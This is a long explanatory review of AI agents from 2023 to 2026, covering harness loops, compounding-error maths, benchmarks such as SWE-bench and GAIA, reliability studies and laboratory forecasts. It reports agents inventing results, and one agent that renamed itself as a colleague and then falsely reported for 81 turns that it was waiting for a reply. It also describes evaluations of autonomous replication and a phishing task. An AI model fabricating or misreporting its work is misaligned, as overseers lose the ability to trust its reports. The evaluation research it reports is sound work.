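# AI agents from 2023 to 2026: the slow start, the jump in late 2025, and how forecasters judged it

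## What an AI agent is and what a plateau would mean

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions through tools such as a browser, a terminal or a code editor. A language model alone only produces text, which a person must then act on, while an agent can run commands and edit files itself, then continue from the results. Programmers began to build agents on large language models in 2023. For more than two years, most people who tried them judged them too unreliable to leave alone with a task. Then, around November and December 2025, many programmers said that coding agents had begun to work. Forecasters pushed their dates for advanced AI further off during 2025, then brought them closer again in 2026. It is not obvious what changed at the end of 2025, because "agents did not work" can mean several things.

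### The loop and the harness

For years the word "agent" had no settled meaning. *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025) defines a large language model (LLM) agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Willison chose this definition after collecting 211 others on Twitter.

Software called the harness, or scaffold, runs the loop and gives the model tools and memory. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a few facts about the computer (such as the current folder) and the user's request. The model may reply by requesting a tool call, such as a command that prints the contents of a file. The harness then runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt, and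 sends the whole prompt to the model again. This repeats until the model replies with a message to the user instead of a tool call.

Willison points out that the growing prompt also serves as the agent's short-term memory. Every model has a context window, which is the maximum amount of text it can process at once. Bolin notes that an agent could exhaust this window by making hundreds of tool calls for a single request. Codex replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a set size. Any such shortening risks losing a detail that the agent needs later.

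Fixing a bug shows the loop at work. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) built a harness for such tasks and tested it on SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python repositories. The agent starts with a description of the problem and a copy of the code. It can search the repository, which returns at most 50 matches, and open a likely file in a window of 100 lines. In one example, the agent opens a 3,093-line file that solves Diophantine equations, whose solutions must be whole numbers. The code in the window classifies an equation of degree above three as a sum of even powers whenever all its coefficients equal 1. The model replies with a short written thought, that the code needs to check that all the powers are the same, and a command that replaces lines 404 to 407. The harness runs the edit through a linter, a program that checks code for errors such as invalid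 syntax. If the linter finds an error, the harness discards the edit and returns the error message. Otherwise, it returns the updated lines, and the agent can run tests, read the failures and edit again. The run counts as a success only if the changed code passes every test.

An agent's performance depends a good deal on its harness. On a subset of 300 SWE-bench tasks, GPT-4 Turbo solved 11% through a plain command line and 18% inside the SWE-agent harness. Agents may therefore improve because of the model or the software around it, and testers can tell which only if they hold one fixed. To compare models alone, SWE-bench publishes results for which every model works in the same minimal harness, a command line and a simple loop.

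### Why long tasks are hard

If a task takes n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and nobody repairs an error, the whole task succeeds with probability p^n. A 20-step task therefore succeeds only 12% of the time when each step is 90% reliable, but 82% of the time when each step is 99% reliable.

| Success per step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps | Steps at which success drops below 80% | Steps at which success drops below 50% |
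|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | under 0.01% | 3 | 7 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 23 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 224 | 693 |

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to show that success falls to a chosen level s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. Raising per-step accuracy from 80% to 90%, a large gain on any test, moves the point where success falls to 50% from four steps to seven. Raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point but makes the feasible task ten times longer. Tests made up of short tasks can therefore give what Sinha and colleagues call an illusion of slowing progress, because scores rise slowly near 100%, where the length of feasible tasks grows fastest.

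Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured the length of tasks in minutes instead of steps. He used test results from the research organisation METR, which records how long people need for each task, and found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fitted the agents' results fairly well. On this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would succeed 25% of the time on two-hour tasks. The same agent would reach 90% only on tasks of about nine minutes, and 99% only on tasks of under a minute.

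All this assumes that a single error sinks the task, but agents can notice an error and undo it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) illustrate the effect with a simple model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or failed for good. At every step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. Without repair, about one run in ten has not failed after 100 steps. With the same error rate but a 25% chance per step of repairing an existing error, about six in ten have not failed. The parameters are illustrative, but the model shows that an agent could become able to finish much longer tasks without becoming more accurate at each step.

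Real agents seem to repair their errors better when an error message appears. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without an outside check, and sometimes make it worse. Programming has many such checks, including linters that flag malformed edits and tests that catch broken functions. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR study behind Ord's data, found that newer models adapted to mistakes much better than older ones, which tended to repeat failed actions. The newer models still struggled without clear feedback. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a simulated survival environment, most agents eventually recovered from errors that the environment reported (one only after 468 rejections), but they lost details of long jobs when no error signal prompted them.

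Wang and colleagues describe a run in which no such signal came. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where a code repository was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. In their study of 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems, 72% of the transcripts contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A language model did the annotation, and the study covers only failures, so it does not show how often agents repair an error and go on to succeed.

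Another weakness of the formula p^n is that it treats each step as independent of earlier ones. Sinha and colleagues gave models the trivial task of keeping a running sum, and supplied both the plan and the numbers. When they inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier steps, accuracy on later steps fell, and larger models were no less prone to this. Reasoning models, which work through a long chain of thought before they answer, did not show the effect. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared the formula with 23,392 runs by ten models and found that the results differed from it in more than one way. One model, Qwen3 30B, solved 22% of long tasks, where p^n predicts 33%. Average success across all ten models fell from 76% on short tasks to about 50% on long ones, but was 52% on very long ones, where the formula predicts a further fall.

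It is unsettled whether an agent's risk of failure rises or falls during a long task. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up his assumption of a constant rate after Gus Hamilton's new analysis of the METR data convinced him that the rate falls. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, replies that curves of success against task length cannot show this. If some tasks are easy for their length and others hard, the easy ones keep the average success rate up at long lengths, and the curve flattens even when the risk within every task is constant. Only repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish a falling risk from a mix of easy and hard tasks. Zhao's analysis of such runs finds no model with a clearly falling rate, under assumptions that the data cannot verify. The measurements are weakest at the level of success that much useful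 work requires. Ord points out that two curves that fit the data about equally well differ twentyfold in the length of task that an agent completes 99% of the time.

### Doing a task once and doing it every time

An agent that solves a task today may fail the same task tomorrow. If an agent succeeds on 60% of its attempts, and each attempt is independent, it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts but an 8% chance of succeeding in all five. The first figure reflects capability, which is whether the agent can do the task at all, and the second reflects reliability, which is how consistently it succeeds when somebody repeats the task or varies it slightly. In 2024, Yang and colleagues found that SWE-agent's average score hardly changed over six runs, although the set of tasks it solved changed considerably.

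An average score does not show how consistently an agent succeeds on each task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this consistency by taking each task's success rate q over repeated runs, computing (2q − 1)², and averaging over tasks. An agent that always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest scores 1, while an agent that solves every task on half of its attempts scores 0. Both are 50% accurate, but a user can learn which tasks to give the consistent one.

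They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks: GAIA, which tests general assistance with web browsing and files, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Accuracy rose substantially. Their combined reliability score includes consistency across runs, robustness to faults and rephrased instructions, and how well agents estimate their own chances of success. It rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, which they call an "industry-wide plateau".

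By design, gains in accuracy do not automatically raise the score, so an agent that fails half as often as its predecessor, but just as unpredictably, may show little improvement. In *New Paper*, a blog post on the same work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that high enough accuracy might make this distinction unimportant. But they argue that high-stakes autonomous work needs success rates of 99.9% to 99.999%, and they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the previous one. They may be right, but neither benchmark centres on programming, where users reported the change of late 2025.

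### Three senses of plateau

The claim that agents had reached a plateau may concern test scores, reliability or practical use, and any of these can stay flat while the others change. Test scores can flatten because the tasks are short and the models already solve nearly all of them, even while the length of task agents can complete keeps growing. Reliability can lag while scores climb, as Rabanser and colleagues report.

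Practical use of agents can stay flat for years while the agents improve. Suppose a job has 50 steps and an agent's error rate per step halves with every new model, from 4% to 2%, 1%, 0.5% and 0.25%. By the p^n formula, its chance of finishing the job rises from 13% to 36%, 61%, 78% and 88%. A user who needs success four times out of five turns down the first four models and adopts the fifth. To that user, agents suddenly start working, though the error rate fell at the same pace throughout. The success rate a real user needs depends on how serious a failure would be and how long it takes to check the work.

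Use can also grow without much gain in reliability. Rabanser and colleagues observe that coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability, because a programmer reviews the output before it takes effect. Reports that people have or haven't started using agents are therefore weak evidence of whether the agents themselves have changed.

It is still unclear whether the capability of AI agents stalled and then jumped in late 2025, or rose steadily past the point where agents became useful. If it stalled and then jumped, measurements on long tasks under constant conditions should show a flat stretch followed by a sudden rise. If it rose steadily, the same measurements should show no sudden change, and only users' reports should change abruptly.

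## 2023 and 2024: the first agents and why they failed

### Auto-GPT and BabyAGI

The first agents to reach a wide public were Auto-GPT, which Toran Richards released on 30 March 2023, and BabyAGI, which Yohei Nakajima released on 2 April. Both were harnesses that anyone could download, and they called OpenAI's existing models in a loop.

An Auto-GPT user typed in a few goals. The program put them in a prompt with a list of commands, such as searching the web or writing to a file. On each turn of the loop, the model replied with its reasoning, a plan and one command. BabyAGI instead kept a to-do list. One call to the model carried out the first task, a second proposed new tasks based on the result, and a third reordered the list. The first version had no tools for acting on the world, so it could only write text about each task.

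*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) formally tested Auto-GPT in November 2023, using 466 questions that people find simple but tedious, such as how many patients a clinical trial on acne had enrolled according to a US government website. Each question has one short correct answer that a program can check. Level 1 questions take at most about five steps, Level 2 questions five to ten, and Level 3 questions any number. People answered 92% correctly, and GPT-4 with plugins (add-on tools for browsing or calculation) answered 15%. But the researchers chose the plugins for each question by hand, so a person did part of the agent's work.

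Auto-GPT, which ran on GPT-4 and chose its own tools, answered 14.4% of the Level 1 questions, 0.4% of the Level 2 questions (one out of 245) and none at Level 3. Its overall score was about 5%, compared with 4% for GPT-4 and 7% for the newer GPT-4 Turbo, both without tools. It was also slower than people, averaging 7.6 minutes on a Level 1 question compared with their 6.8. Mialon and colleagues, one of whom worked on Auto-GPT, suspected that the way it prompted GPT-4 explained its poor results.

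GAIA scores rose quickly after that. In October 2024, *Long Term Memory* (2024) reported that a system built on GPT-4o and o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, scored 41% on the 300 questions whose answers are secret and 46% on the public ones. The best 2025 run in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) scored 65% on the public questions. Researchers were still using GAIA in 2026, including Rabanser and colleagues in their study of reliability.

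### How the early runs went wrong

The most detailed account of failure comes from *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), published by ARC Evals, the group that later became METR. The researchers wanted to know how close agents were to surviving on their own by earning money, buying computing power and installing copies of themselves. They built four agents with the same basic loop as Auto-GPT, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude. Each agent attempted 12 tasks that the researchers considered easier than surviving unaided. The easiest was to find a password in a file system. One of the hardest was to get a consenting student's login details through a phishing email. A human overseer stopped actions that could do harm and overrode refusals, but did not help with the tasks.

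Nine of the 48 runs succeeded. Four of these were the password search, which every agent completed. The other five were spread across three tasks: placing a phone call through an online service, listing the most-read BBC articles and finding a fact on Wikipedia. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks.

The agents often wrote sensible plans and carried out many of the individual steps. In the email task, one agent took more than a hundred actions. It gave the background research to a subagent, a second copy of the model that starts with an empty prompt, but didn't mention that the target was at Harvard. The subagent researched a different person with the same name, and the agent wrote its email around that person's interests. The mistake produced no error message, and the agent never revisited it. The agent then built an unconvincing copy of the university's login page and tried to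 sign up for web hosting with an invented email address, although it had a real one. The run ended with the agent repeatedly clicking the wrong element on a web page.

Such loops were common, and for one of the four agents they ended more than half of the tasks it failed. Agents also made up results, such as the names and email addresses of a company's new employees, and misread errors, such as by blaming invalid credentials when the fault was in their own code. The Claude agent had to make sure that its harness would restart after a crash. It guessed where the program was, wrote a restart script based on that guess, and tested the script with a command that would have shut the agent down if the researchers had not put a dummy program in its place.

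Memory explains some of this. The simplest of the four agents deleted its oldest actions from the prompt once the context window was full, and an agent that has lost the record of a failed attempt may well repeat it. Kinniment and colleagues also ran the models at temperature zero, which removes the randomness from a model's choice of words, and they thought the loops might be sensitive to small changes in this setting. They doubted that looping would improve predictably with larger models, but expected rapid gains from better harnesses and further training. They had slight evidence that further training helps, because the released version of GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than an earlier version, even though OpenAI had trained it further only to be helpful and harmless.

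### The benchmarks of 2023

Several academic groups built larger tests in the same months. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 models in eight environments, including a Linux terminal, databases, a card game and household chores in a text-based game. GPT-4 came first in six of the eight. It completed 78% of the chores, 42% of the terminal tasks and 32% of the database tasks, and the paper concluded that even GPT-4 was not yet "a practically usable agent". The overall score compares models only with one another, so it doesn't measure how far they were from human performance.

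Liu and colleagues also counted how runs ended and averaged the results over all the models. In the database tasks, 53% of runs failed because the model did not write its command in the required format. In the household game, 64% ended with an action that the game did not allow. In environments that tolerated more mistakes, agents ran out of turns or repeated themselves, which ended 68% of the runs that searched a large store of linked facts. Most of the 27 models were small and much weaker than GPT-4, so these shares overstate how often the best agents of the time failed in these ways.

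In *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-sharing site and a system for managing a shop's content, and wrote 812 tasks for agents to complete on them. In one, the agent must find the art museums in Pittsburgh, plan a short route between them and write the route into a file in a code repository. A program checks whether the file contains the right route, however the agent produced it. The best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of the tasks. Five computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample of 170 tasks, taking under two minutes per task on average.

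Some of the tasks are impossible by design, and the prompt at first told the agent to stop if it judged a task to be impossible. With that instruction, GPT-4 gave up on 55% of the possible tasks and completed 11.70% overall. The 14.41% comes from a prompt without it. The weaker GPT-3.5 tended to invent answers or repeat invalid actions until it ran out of steps, rather than give up.

WebArena also provided early evidence about reliability. Zhou and colleagues wrote its tasks from templates, each of which could produce several versions of a request, such as "fork metaseq" (make a personal copy of one code project) and "fork all repos from Facebook". Among 61 templates on which GPT models had some success, GPT-4 completed every version of only four.

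By 2025, some researchers had moved to a smaller set of 165 checked tasks. *WebATLAS* (2025) justifies the move by saying that many original tasks are impossible, and cites the human score of 78% as evidence. That score is weak evidence, because Zhou and colleagues traced half of the students' failures to misread requests and to incomplete answers or actions, and in most of the other cases the students took actions that didn't address the task.

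SWE-bench, the set of programming problems described above, had the lowest starting score of all. When it was released in October 2023, the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started from about 90,000 changes that programmers had proposed to public Python projects. They kept only those that resolved a reported issue and made at least one failing test pass, so every problem has a known human solution.

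However, Claude 2 was not working as an agent. A keyword search picked out files that resembled the problem description, and the model had to write its whole correction in a single reply, without opening other files or running tests. In almost half of the cases with a mid-sized prompt, the search found none of the files that needed changing. But Claude 2 solved only 4.8% of the problems even when the researchers gave it the right files, so finding the code was a small part of the difficulty.

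### The benchmarks of 2024

The tests of 2024 came closer to office work. *OSWorld* (2024) contains 369 tasks on real operating systems, in which the agent has to use ordinary applications and often move between them. The best model completed about 12% of the tasks, compared with about 72% for people. A successor, OSWorld 2.0, followed in 2026.

*τ-bench* (2024) tests customer service. As *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version, describes the design, a language model plays a customer with a goal, such as changing a flight, and the agent has to meet the request by calling tools without breaking the company's written policy. The original benchmark introduced a measure for repeated trials, pass^k, which is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If an agent succeeds c times in n trials of a task, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose k of the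 c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k of the n trials:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over all tasks.

An agent that succeeds in six trials out of eight scores 75% on that task for k = 1, 54% for k = 2 and zero for k = 8, where k is the number of trials that must all succeed. GPT-4o, the best model when the benchmark launched, solved fewer than half of the tasks in a single attempt. In the retail tasks, its score for eight successes in a row was below 25%. Companies that let an agent handle refunds would care more about the score for repeated success than the score for a single attempt.

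τ-bench is still in use in 2026, with repairs. *J-tau* reports that, even after revision, it contains tasks that nobody can solve or that have no single correct outcome, and that its method of combining scores overestimates some models. Faulty tasks of this kind put a ceiling on the scores, and agents that have reached the ceiling will look as if they had stopped improving.

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, December 2024) simulates a small software company with its own websites, files and chat, where language models play the colleagues whom the agent has to ask for information. In the first version of the paper, the best agent completed 24% of the tasks on its own. In a later revision, with newer models, the figure is 30%. Agents completed a fair number of the simpler tasks but not the long ones. The scoring gives partial credit for intermediate steps, so it can show progress on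 tasks that no agent finishes. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) extends the simulation with a much larger set of tools, on the grounds that the simulation resembles real work more closely than other benchmarks do.

### The first products

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition presented Devin, which it called the first AI software engineer. Devin was an agent with its own terminal, code editor and browser, and it solved 13.86% of a sample of 570 SWE-bench problems. *Agents Write Code Faster, Cheaper*, a review of 2025 from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, describes this as a rise in the best score from 1.96% to 13.86%. The two scores come from different methods, since Claude 2, which scored 1.96%, had to write its correction in a single reply, while Devin could look through the code, run it and try again.

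One model's scores show how much of the rise came from the loop. Jimenez and colleagues allowed GPT-4 Turbo only one reply to each of the 300 problems that Yang and colleagues used to compare harnesses.

| Model | Method | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | One reply, retrieved files | All 2,294 | 1.96% |
| Claude 3 Opus | One reply, retrieved files | All 2,294 | 3.79% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | One reply, retrieved files | 300 | 2.67% |
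| GPT-4 Turbo | Loop with a command line | 300 | 11% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Loop with the SWE-agent harness | 300 | 18% |
| Devin | Loop with its own tools | 570 | 13.86% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Loop with a simple harness | 500 (Verified) | 49% |

The loop and the harness together raised GPT-4 Turbo's score almost sevenfold, with no change to the model. With the same method, the score roughly doubled from Claude 2 to Claude 3 Opus. Much of the jump in early 2024 therefore came from letting models act at all.

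The last row uses SWE-bench Verified, a cleaner set of problems that OpenAI selected with the benchmark's makers in 2024. Some of the original SWE-bench problems had vague descriptions, or tests so specific that they rejected valid solutions, according to *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024). SWE-bench Verified is easier than the full set, so the rise from 18% to 49% overstates the improvement.

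Claude 3.5 Sonnet also brought the first widely available agent that operates a computer through its screen. Anthropic released this feature, called "computer use", as a public test in October 2024. The harness sends the model a picture of the screen, and the model replies with a position to click or text to type. WebArena's agents had instead chosen from a numbered list of each page's elements. Anthropic reported a score of 14.9% on OSWorld, or 22% when the agent could take more steps, and warned that the feature was experimental and error-prone. The method could work on any program with a window, but at these scores an agent would fail at least three tasks in four.

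### Whether the first two years were a plateau

Test scores rose in 2023 and 2024. The best result on GAIA went from 15% to about 41% in eleven months, and the rise was larger for autonomous systems, because Auto-GPT had started at 5%. SWE-bench scores also rose steeply, even after allowing for the new method and the cleaner problems.

Contamination could have inflated such scores, since the SWE-bench problems and their solutions are public and models may have seen them in training. Jimenez and colleagues checked for this in 2023 by comparing problems from before and after the start of that year. They found little difference for most models, though GPT-4, which they tested on a quarter of the set, did worse on the newer problems. Contamination is a greater concern for later models. By the end of 2025 the best agents scored above 80% on SWE-bench Verified, and in February 2026 OpenAI declared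 that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI's audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and that at least 59% of 138 problems that models often failed had tests that rejected correct solutions. Contamination raises scores, while faulty tests lower them. The rise from 2% was probably real despite these faults, because scores on GAIA, whose test answers are secret, rose over the same period.

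There is too little evidence to tell how reliability changed over this period. GPT-4 fully completed four of 61 templates in 2023, and GPT-4o's results over eight trials in 2024 also showed poor consistency, but these results come from different tests and cannot establish a trend. The models that Rabanser and colleagues later compared go back only to early 2024.

The word "plateau" best describes the agents' practical use. *Agents Write Code Faster, Cheaper* says that at the start of 2025 most observers thought agents were good for routine code, documentation and small tests, but that experienced engineers were better at anything strategic. Agents were even less useful outside programming. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Newport argues that even a year later no other kind of work had an agent comparable to the coding tools. Both judgements are retrospective and neither source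 measured use, but they are consistent with the scores. Going from solving 2% of problems to solving half of them is a very large improvement, but the user still has to check every result and redo half of them.

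## What researchers at the leading laboratories expected, 2023 to mid-2025

Researchers at the leading laboratories knew how often agents failed, but some still predicted when agents would work. Their clearest forecasts date from spring 2024 to June 2025, and the dates predicted in most of the forecasts about programming have now passed. Their reasons matter as much as the dates, because one researcher expected steady progress to look sudden.

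### Spring 2024: reliability and practice at longer tasks

In spring 2024 Sholto Douglas, who then worked on Google's Gemini models, said in the Dwarkesh Patel podcast episode *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken — How LLMs actually think* that agents had not taken off because models lacked "nines of reliability". Each extra nine is an improvement in how often a model succeeds at a step, from 90% to 99% to 99.9%. He disagreed with Patel's suggestion that the obstacle was models' inability to stay with a task for hours or weeks. Douglas thought GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra were not good enough, but that the next increase in model size might add the extra nine. Agents might therefore arrive suddenly, as a "step function".

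Patel objected that this was still the problem of long tasks, since every added step is another chance to fail. Douglas agreed, but he thought the solution was to make each step more reliable, because a chain of tasks that fails at 90% reliability per step can succeed at 99%. Trenton Bricken, who worked at Anthropic, compared this with research on abilities that seem to emerge suddenly as models grow. If only fully correct answers count on a test, a skill that improves gradually can seem to appear all at once.

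The formula p^n has the same consequence for agents, as Douglas pointed out more than a year and a half before programmers reported a sudden change. He also complained that nobody had properly studied success on long tasks. Academic tests mostly posed single problems, and he thought even SWE-bench tasks represented less than an hour of work. He wanted to know how success varied between tasks of minutes, hours and days. METR began to measure this systematically a year later.

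In May 2024 John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, led the company's post-training, which turns a model that only continues text into a useful assistant. He told Patel that month, in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder) — Reasoning, RLHF, & plan for 2027 AGI*, that models could do far more involved tasks within one or two years. His example was a whole coding project, in which the model would take high-level instructions, write the files, test them, look at the output and perhaps try again.

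Schulman's main reason was that most training data showed single steps. He thought that training models to carry out longer projects, by almost any method, should therefore improve them a lot, and this work had barely begun. He also expected better models to learn to recover from errors after seeing only a few examples, because he had seen models generalise from very little before. Early versions of ChatGPT claimed to have sent emails or ordered a taxi, so OpenAI added about 30 training examples in which the model explained that it could not do such things. The model then became more accurate about many abilities that the examples did not cover.

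Schulman thought progress on long tasks might come in jumps. He reasoned that people probably use the same mental processes to plan for next month as for the next decade, so a model that learned to plan at all might quickly manage much longer tasks. But he didn't expect training on long tasks to fix everything, because models might still lack taste, handle ambiguity badly, or get stuck for mundane reasons such as being unable to use a program's interface. Patel asked him when AI would replace him in his own job, and Schulman answered "maybe five years", which means about 2029.

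People were already talking about a plateau. Patel pointed out that no model since GPT-4 seemed significantly better, and asked whether the laboratories were running out of useful training data. Schulman replied that the wait was weak evidence of a plateau, because a new generation of models takes a long time to prepare and train. Meanwhile, GPT-4 had gained about 100 points in a rating based on head-to-head comparisons, mostly through post-training.

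### The executives' statements of early 2025

The best-known forecast about agents came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote in *Reflections* in January 2025 that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and materially change what companies produce (Altman, 2025). Others soon made similar forecasts without the "may". Newport recounts that Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, said 2025 would be the year ChatGPT went from being very smart to doing things in the real world, such as filling in paperwork and booking hotel rooms. An Axios article on Weil's remarks declared 2025 "the year of AI agents".

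Altman was more guarded in February. In *Three Observations*, he imagined an agent that could eventually do most of what a software engineer with a few years' experience at a top company could do, on tasks of up to a couple of days. It would need a lot of supervision and be surprisingly bad at some things, but it would matter because a company could run a thousand or a million copies. He gave no date. On 10 June, he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that agents capable of "real cognitive work" had already arrived.

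The forecast that was easiest to check came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in March 2025 that he thought AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, examined this claim around October 2025 in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* The 90% forecast was due by then and, as he understood it, had not come true, though he called the situation somewhat complicated.

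Greenblatt also thought that the share of code written by AI was a poor measure. AI probably wrote most of the code Anthropic's engineers added to the company's projects, yet employees estimated that it made them only 20% to 40% faster. An engineer still has to decide what to build, explain it to the agent and check the result. A company where AI writes essentially all of the code might therefore be slightly more productive than before, or many times more.

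### May 2025: Douglas and Bricken revise their view

Douglas had moved to Anthropic by May 2025, when he and Bricken spoke to Patel in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* He said the biggest change of the past year was that reinforcement learning had finally worked on language models. He meant reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that pass an automatic check, such as a test of the code. He thought it had conclusively produced expert performance only in mathematics and competitive programming, and that agents that worked for long periods were still taking their "first stumbling steps".

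He then predicted that between the end of 2025 and May 2026, software agents would do close to a day of a junior engineer's work, or a couple of hours of quite competent independent work. He asked to be held to this prediction. Bricken agreed but expected the results to vary a lot between tasks. Agents could already save a programmer a whole day on routine website code.

Douglas no longer believed that reliability had been the main obstacle. He said agents could solve intellectually difficult problems that were narrowly defined, but struggled when they lacked context, when a change spread across many files, or when a task required exploration. They did well wherever they had a good feedback loop. Bricken still favoured the old explanation. He pointed out that in early 2024 people had used models through a chat window and copied text back and forth, while newer tools such as Anthropic's Claude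 Code let an agent fetch its own context.

The disagreement bears on whether there was a plateau. If the main obstacle was errors at each step, steady improvement would eventually take agents past a threshold in every kind of work. If it was missing context and weak feedback, agents would improve one field at a time, as developers built the necessary tools and training tasks, and might make no progress in other fields. Both obstacles could affect the same agent, since an agent that finds the right files also makes fewer mistakes.

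Programming came first because tests can give feedback on code but not on an essay. Douglas said the laboratories' priorities also played a part. Coding was very valuable, the companies were short of people, and researchers admired a model that could beat them at a mathematics competition much more than one that could build a spreadsheet. As a result, fewer people worked on computer use, which Douglas admitted he had expected to be somewhat better by then.

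Patel doubted that computer use was only months away. He said researchers had trained a language model on two trillion words or word fragments in 2007, long before the methods existed to make such models broadly useful. He suggested that the poor demonstrations of computer use might be just as early. Douglas replied that models could already see a screen and reason about what was on it, and that computer use was only slightly harder than programming to turn into tasks with clear feedback. He predicted that by May 2026 an agent would be able to book flights and apply three successive effects to a photograph in Photoshop.

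He was much less confident about tax returns. He said that by May 2026 an agent could click through tax software but might well miss something, so people could not trust it with the whole job. By the end of 2026, it would reliably fill in expense reports and point out items it was unsure about. It could do a full tax return only if someone at a laboratory cared enough to train it on the tax code, which he guessed would take one person a month. Patel took this to mean that agents would still fail at jobs they hadn't been trained for. Bricken disagreed, and thought a working memory and access to a person's accounts were the harder part.

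Their boldest claim was that AI would very likely be able to take over a white-collar worker's job within two years, and almost certainly within five. Both argued that this would happen even if the methods stopped improving, because companies could collect training data for one job after another, and the data would cost much less than the salaries at stake.

### How the forecasts turned out

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in February 2026 that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). This is one programmer's judgement, but it gives a rough date to compare the forecasts with.

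| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schulman, May 2024 | Models carry out whole coding projects | May 2025 to May 2026 | Roughly right, if agents began to work in December 2025 |
| Altman, January 2025 | First agents may "join the workforce" and change companies' output | End of 2025 | Too early, except perhaps in programming |
| Weil, early 2025 | ChatGPT does errands such as booking hotels | End of 2025 | Too early as a description of everyday use |
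| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | Missed, on Greenblatt's understanding |
| Douglas and Bricken, May 2025 | Agents do close to a junior engineer's day, or a couple of hours of competent work | End of 2025 to May 2026 | Roughly right at the lower end |
| Douglas, May 2025 | Agents reliably fill in expense reports | End of 2026 | Not yet due |
| Douglas, May 2025 | AI can take over a white-collar worker's job | 2027 to 2030 | Not yet due |

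Schulman's forecast looks good partly because it was vague. Two months before the interview, Devin could already write files, run them and try again, though it failed on most SWE-bench problems. Schulman's description went beyond Devin only if he meant an agent that usually succeeded, and he gave no success rate. His reason for the forecast has held up better than its wording. Douglas also attributed the largest gains of 2025 to training on whole tasks with checkable results, though in 2024 he had hoped larger models would be more reliable.

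The forecast by Douglas and Bricken is also imprecise, since a day's work is three or four times as long as a couple of hours. Greenblatt estimated that in October 2025 agents succeeded about half the time on engineering tasks inside an AI company that would take a person 1.5 hours or slightly less. By that estimate, the tasks agents could complete half the time already took a person close to a couple of hours before the period began, but that success rate hardly makes them "quite competent".

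Altman said in June 2025 that capable agents had arrived. Karpathy put their arrival six months later. They may have used different standards, because an agent can do real cognitive work on some tasks and still fail too often for a programmer to rely on it. The forecasts for 2025 were clearly too optimistic outside programming, where Newport found no comparable agents a year later.

### Anthropic's expectation of powerful AI by early 2027

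The most ambitious forecast came from Anthropic as a company. In March 2025 it sent AI policy recommendations to the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, and it wrote in the announcement that it expected "powerful AI" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt knew of no other AI company with an official date of this kind.

Amodei had defined powerful AI in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* as AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming and mathematics. It would also be an agent, able to use a keyboard, a mouse and the internet, and to work alone on a task for hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification as a good employee would. A company could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei called this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

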